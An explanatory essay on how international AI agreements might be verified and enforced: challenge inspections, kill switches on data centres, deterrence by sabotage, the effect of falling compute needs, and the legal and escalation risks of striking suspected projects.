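A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which the other must give within five days. It can also request a challenge inspection. This idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft reverses the voting rule. An inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. If both agreed, the inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours, though it would have a say in who the inspectors were.

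The draft has no separate rule for a state that refuses access anyway. The council could find a violation and call for sanctions, but that also takes consensus. The draft handles declared sites better, because the owner must switch off the chips if inspectors can't verify what they are being used for. A state that refuses access there loses the use of its chips, without anyone having to prove that it did anything wrong.

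The draft relies on individual governments to deal with hidden sites. A party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, as long as they were necessary and proportionate. It should normally try sanctions and other measures first, and it must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The council reviews the action afterwards, so in an emergency the attacking party judges the evidence itself.

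### The AI 2040 plan

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in July 2026 in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it Plan A because it is what they think should happen, and they stress that it is not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

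The plan allows development to continue slowly and in public. Companies would publish all their AI research, so that every government could see what the others were doing and object to it. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the enforcement in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, while the others verified the results. Each side would hold kill switches for computers its rival built after the deal, or would put its own new data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

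Computing outside the declared data centres would be the main sign of cheating. If a state obstructed verification, the deal could break down, and the state would then lose its newest computers. Refusal would therefore carry an immediate penalty, which the IAEA could not impose in 1993. However, each government would also have the power to decide that the deal had broken down, and a false alarm could destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

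Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. According to the plan, secret projects that use smuggled chips would probably fall behind the public ones.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would keep an agreement to stop. Armed forces want some of the abilities it would prohibit, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think a different restraint already exists, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, or risks losing control of it, its rivals will sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should deter states from trying.

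*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses that starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. Next come open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

A state can expect sabotage if even one rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. The threat also gives rivals leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. If the government refused, its rivals would have to rely on their spies. Unlike the draft treaty, this proposal has no council to review the decision to sabotage a project, even afterwards.

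*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and sabotage them. It cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving states with only missile threats, which would be dangerously unstable.

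Covert sabotage is risky partly because training runs are unpredictable. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an attack can pass for an ordinary failure, but a government could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. Another risk is that tampering could damage a model's safeguards and leave its dangerous abilities intact.

| Proposal | What counts as suspicious | If a state refuses inspection | Who decides |
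|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Weak national oversight of civilian AI | Probably no certificate, so trade bans | The certifying organisation, then importing states |
| 2025 draft treaty | Unregistered clusters, training above the limits, restricted research | Switch-off at declared sites; otherwise a dispute, sanctions or force | The United States and China jointly, or one state in an emergency |
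| AI 2040 plan | Computing capacity outside declared data centres | The deal may collapse, and the newest computers with it | Each rival |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A bid for dominance, or a risk of losing control | Rivals rely on spies and may attack | Any rival |

### When frontier models need less compute

The proposals that track or target computing equipment all become weaker if dangerous AI needs less of it. On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its recent models had used, backslashN argued that this was very bad news for agreements based on compute. AI 2040 proposes publishing new algorithms, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If fairly small clusters are enough, publication also helps projects that cheat.

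Rodriguez and Cox's 99% figure is less reassuring for projects that a state runs or protects. One per cent of today's 20 million chips is 200,000, enough for about seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days. Those chips have many owners and would be hard to gather in one place. But a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a single secret project. If the project could connect them all and use them at 40% of their peak speed, it would finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about two days.

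In a reply to backslashN, the user 2001zhaozhao concludes more cautiously that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so the pause could not last as long. That seems right. The plan needs secret projects to stay behind the public ones, and they could still do so if the public projects had far more chips. That would be enough to prevent a secret project from dominating the world, but it would help less if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because a secret project would eventually reach that level too.

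The plan partly anticipates this problem and would steer companies towards progress from larger computers, which, unlike algorithms, don't spread to secret projects. But its supporters don't regard the matter as settled, and *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, still includes the question of what governments or companies could do soon to make secret projects much less viable.

The draft treaty has more room for error because its limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in about two and a half years. The draft assumes a threefold gain, which would give a little over four years. Its restrictions on research are meant to stop these gains, so the treaty depends on enforcing them. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ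 about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. It concedes that foreign intelligence might miss a handful of people working on a new approach with common hardware.

Sabotage also becomes harder. A 41-megawatt data centre is a visible target, but a rival would have trouble finding ten small ones and might attack a few unrelated ones by mistake. Certification depends least on compute, though national regulators would also have trouble finding small projects in their own countries.

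### Force on limited evidence

The last resort in Karnofsky's proposal was sanctions, cyberwarfare or military attack. The case for an attack needs all of the following to be true:

1. The project exists, and the attacker knows where it is.
2. It would probably cause a catastrophe if it continued.
3. An attack would stop it.
4. Nothing milder would work in time.
5. The attack would not set off something equally bad.

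Governments have been wrong about targets before. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample had seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States never produced convincing proof that the factory had made nerve gas. A data centre would be harder to judge, because training an AI model leaves no chemical trace to test.

An attacker would also need evidence that the model itself was dangerous, perhaps from a defector or stolen test results. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of danger, because every major power has reasons to hide its military AI.

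An attack might only delay the project and lead the state to hide it better. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. An AI project could recover faster than either nuclear program if it had kept copies of its weights elsewhere.

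Milder measures are slow and only partly effective. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China after years of export controls, through routes including universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. But such measures can still be worth trying. In 1994, a negotiated nuclear freeze in North Korea achieved more than the Security Council had, without a war.

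Escalation is the gravest risk, because the states most able to run a large secret AI project include several with nuclear weapons. Suppose an attacker puts the chance that the project exists at 70%, the chance that it would otherwise cause a catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that bombing would stop it at 50%. These numbers are invented. The chance that the attack prevents a catastrophe is

0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.5%

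If the attack also has a 5% chance of starting a major war, it makes sense only if the catastrophe would be at least 1.4 times as bad as the war. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will easily accept that. But if the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the war, the same reasoning would justify an attack with only a one in 2,000 combined chance of preventing the catastrophe. At those stakes, almost any suspicion would justify an attack, even on a harmless project. States would need a minimum standard of evidence that applies however bad the feared catastrophe is.

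The strongest states would also judge everyone else. The United States could bomb a data centre in a small country, but no country could safely bomb one in the United States. A powerful state might also call a project dangerous because it was a commercial threat. The draft treaty usefully forbids using attacks as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, but a council that needs consensus could hardly condemn an attack by one of its own members.

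Such attacks have weak support in international law. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who accept earlier action usually require an attack to be imminent, and it is doubtful that a training run meets that requirement. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike.

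The idea has nevertheless reached the American policy debate. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former Obama-era national security adviser that urges the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development.

### International talks in late 2026

In early December 2026, no treaty limited the compute a state could use for AI training or gave foreign inspectors the right to enter its data centres. International talks had produced mostly principles and forums. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither has the power to inspect. The United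 States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not agree on a way to check compliance.

The technology for a more ambitious deal isn't ready either. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a declared data centre is off, because it draws little power and gives off little heat. But a shutdown would also stop the ordinary services that run on the same chips, and it would not reveal whether Quillback's chips were still running at the air base.
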